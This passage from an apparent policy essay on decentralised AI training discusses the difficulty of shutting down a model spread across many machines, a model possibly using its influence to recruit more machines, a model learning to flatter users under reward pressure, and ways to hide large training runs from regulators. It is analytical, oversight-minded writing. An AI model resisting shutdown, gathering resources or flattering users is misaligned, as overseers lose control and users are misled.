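The benefit would be considerable, because anyone who downloads open weights can train away a model's safeguards, whereas Long expects changes to a split model to need the agreement of many participants. But a thief may not need the weights, because someone with enough access to the model's answers can train another model to imitate them. Kryś and colleagues list this technique, called distillation, among the ways that AI capabilities spread.

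The main objection is that splitting the weights makes the model harder to test as well as harder to steal. Testers need gradients to search for hidden triggers and activations to run probes. If nobody holds the whole model, they can get these only through the network, with whatever access its participants agree to give them. The rule that prevents malicious changes also lets reluctant participants delay the removal of a backdoor that testers find.

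A project could give a few independent testers a full copy of the model, but those testers would become targets for thieves. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm some facts about hidden weights, but they are far too slow to replace most tests. For now, a project has to choose how much secrecy to give up to allow inspection.

### A model without an off switch

A company can shut down a model in its own data centre by cutting the power, but a model spread across strangers' machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay online. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his approach. The chance to earn money from the model gives participants a reason to stay and others a reason to join. A model that could influence people might also use that influence to add more machines.

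How hard the model is to stop depends on how the network divides it. Suppose the operator of each of the forty nodes has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to shut down. If every node has a full copy, the model stops only if all forty shut down, and the chance of that is 1.5 per cent. If the model is split into eight stages of five nodes each, it stops as soon as one stage has no nodes left, and the chance of that is 99.9 per cent. But the remaining nodes could restore the missing stage from a checkpoint, so whoever controls the checkpoints comes close to being able to shut the model down.

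If only half of the operators are willing to stop, the chance that a stage empties falls to 22 per cent. Treating their decisions as independent is also generous, because all the operators would be giving up income from the same model.

Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could disrupt a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining it and sending false gradient updates. This would be affordable with the $190 deposit described earlier. If each false update had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, it would cost the sender $9.50 on average. Sending 20 in each of 100 rounds would cost about $19,000 in lost deposits, plus whatever it took to get the updates accepted. If the network caught every false update before using it, the same attempt would cost $380,000 and have no effect on the run.

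Better verification therefore makes a run harder to stop from outside. Long acknowledges this and writes that physical measures, such as disrupting communications, might then be the only option. But sabotage was already a poor way to stop a run, because rivals and criminals could use it as easily as a government could, and it has no effect on a model that has already finished training. If better checks rule out sabotage, that is a reason to build a proper shutdown mechanism into the network rather than leave the checks weak.

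Kryś and colleagues compare such a network with ordinary open weights. Anyone can copy open weights, but running a large model for many users still takes specialised hardware, most of it in data centres where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might leave governments nowhere to intervene. None of the runs described here was fully peer-to-peer. Pluralis could have stopped its run by shutting down its own nodes, and Covenant-72B depended on one validator and a commercial storage company.

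### Runs that escape oversight

Some laws use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Someone planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ could split it evenly across machines rented from four cloud companies, each of which would see only 7.5 × 10²⁴. The law counts the total, so splitting the run wouldn't exempt it, but the authorities would find it harder to notice.

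Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Cloud companies might detect it from the amount of data moving between particular addresses, but only if they shared information with one another. Training methods that rarely exchange data make detection harder, and an evader could delay some exchanges to disguise the pattern.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call such fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power, even across several sites, to train a frontier model, so a government has few companies to watch. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication, and therefore fewer large buildings and new cables.

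Volunteer networks raise a different problem because they may have no company for a regulator to question. Kryś and colleagues expect these networks to help spread powerful capabilities, particularly if the companies that now publish model weights stop doing so. They recommend judging the networks by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what is already available. If open runs stay far behind the frontier and defences improve in time, governments may not need to intervene.

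### How far behind the open networks are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031.

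Epoch AI doubts that the networks can recruit enough machines for that. At Folding@home's peak speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From such comparisons, Epoch concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000.

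Epoch expects this to allow another three to six years of growth at the current rate, but at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take only 2.8 years. By then the frontier would have grown nearly a hundredfold and would still be about 20 times ahead. This supports Epoch's main conclusion that the open networks are unlikely to catch up this decade.

Covenant-72B came out three months after the estimate. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is within the range Epoch had given for the largest earlier runs, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Three months is too short to show whether the growth has slowed.

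Long expects much larger networks. He notes that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100 GPUs Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models, so the comparison only shows how much equipment a reward can attract. Companies' training clusters are also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, they could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than half of what Bitcoin mining used in 2022.

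Spreading training over more machines also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI extrapolates that training on 10,000 nodes could take six times as much computing as central training to reach the same quality. A model can still be dangerous without matching the most capable ones. Training methods keep improving, so a network with as much computing as was used to train GPT-4 could now train a considerably better model than GPT-4.

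### Wider access and the power of large owners

Long, like Kryś and colleagues, sees a political case for open networks. If a few companies supply the AI that everyone uses, they gain a great deal of influence over other people. Long gives the example of an AI tutor that belongs to an oligopoly and teaches students what an oligopoly is. He also argues that smaller countries could own part of a shared model and help decide how it behaves, instead of depending on models that foreign companies build under foreign laws.

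Kryś and colleagues add that such training could use private data, because the owners wouldn't have to hand it to a central company. Countries could cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' records abroad. The training would still need protection against data leaking through the gradients.

But Long's plan gives participants ownership in proportion to the computing they contribute, so rich participants could buy control. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Covenant's network, the largest it had found, had an effective speed of about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for a frontier data centre. An owner who contributed 1 per cent of one such data centre's capacity would supply 77 per cent of the enlarged network's computing. Long concedes that larger contributors would have more influence, but expects power to be less concentrated than it is now.

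The network could limit each owner's share of the votes. This would require identifying which nodes belong to the same owner, and an owner could evade the limit by posing as several owners (a Sybil attack). Checking identities would help, but whoever checked them could refuse people. A committee chosen by the participants might be more acceptable in that role than one company, as long as people could replace its members.

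### What the added cost does

Untrusted machines make training more expensive, and some people might welcome that as a way to slow AI down. If the computing used at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a measure that multiplies the cost of training by c sets a project back by

ln c / ln 5 years.

| Measure | Cost of training multiplied by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | 1.10 to 1.13 | Three to four weeks |
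| Doing every job twice | 2 | Five months |
| Using 10,000 nodes, on Epoch AI's extrapolation | 6 | 13 months |
| Proving every step in zero knowledge | About 1,000 | More than four years |

The formula assumes that the project's budget stays the same. A delay makes the model safer only if people use the time, for example to test it or prepare defences. A delay may also let a less careful rival get ahead. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 1999, when he wrote that a national ban on AI would move his project to another country. He also saw delay itself as a danger, because he feared that nanotechnology might destroy humanity before AI arrived.

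A law or agreement could impose the same burdens on every developer, so that none gains by avoiding them. That would take international cooperation and a way to find hidden training runs. Long suggests that developers who pool their machines have less reason to race. But the networks they form compete with one another, and Bittensor replaced Covenant's training system with a rival one within months of their split. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to adopt any decentralised method that works better than their own, which would preserve their lead.

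### Correct training towards a bad goal

Suppose a company rewards its model for answers that customers rate highly, and the model learns to flatter them. This can happen even if all forty nodes compute their gradients correctly, every replay matches and every proof is valid. The checks establish only that the new parameters follow from the old ones, the data and the loss, not that reducing this loss makes the model honest or useful.

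Verification still matters to people who work on a model's goals. A carefully chosen objective is of little use if a participant can secretly replace it, and researchers can't learn much from a failed experiment if they don't know what the machines computed. But someone has to choose the objective before any of these checks can apply, and a network of strangers has no obvious advantage in choosing it. Participants who earn money from a model may prefer a version that flatters users if customers pay more for it.

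### The same checks on trusted machines

A company could adopt most of these defences without letting strangers join the project. It could publish hashes of its data, require several people to approve a release, isolate its modules and replay a random sample of the work. Many of the checks would also work better inside a company, because guards can keep attackers away from sealed hardware and replay takes less computation when every machine has the same type of GPU.

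The company could also spread its work over many sites without relying on strangers, and if it owned every site, it could shut them all down. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

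If a company ran these checks on itself, they would not be independent. It could switch them off when a deadline approached, whereas an open network can't do without them for long, because somebody will cheat. The company could give some of the release keys to outsiders and let an independent auditor choose which steps to replay. The auditor would need the right to publish failures, because otherwise the company could ignore them.

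Regular tests could replace some of the pressure from real attackers. A small team could secretly falsify steps in a trial run and see whether the checkers notice. If the checkers replay 1 per cent of the steps, they should find at least one of 300 false steps about 95 per cent of the time. If they repeatedly find none, something is wrong with the replay system, and the company can find the fault before a real saboteur does.
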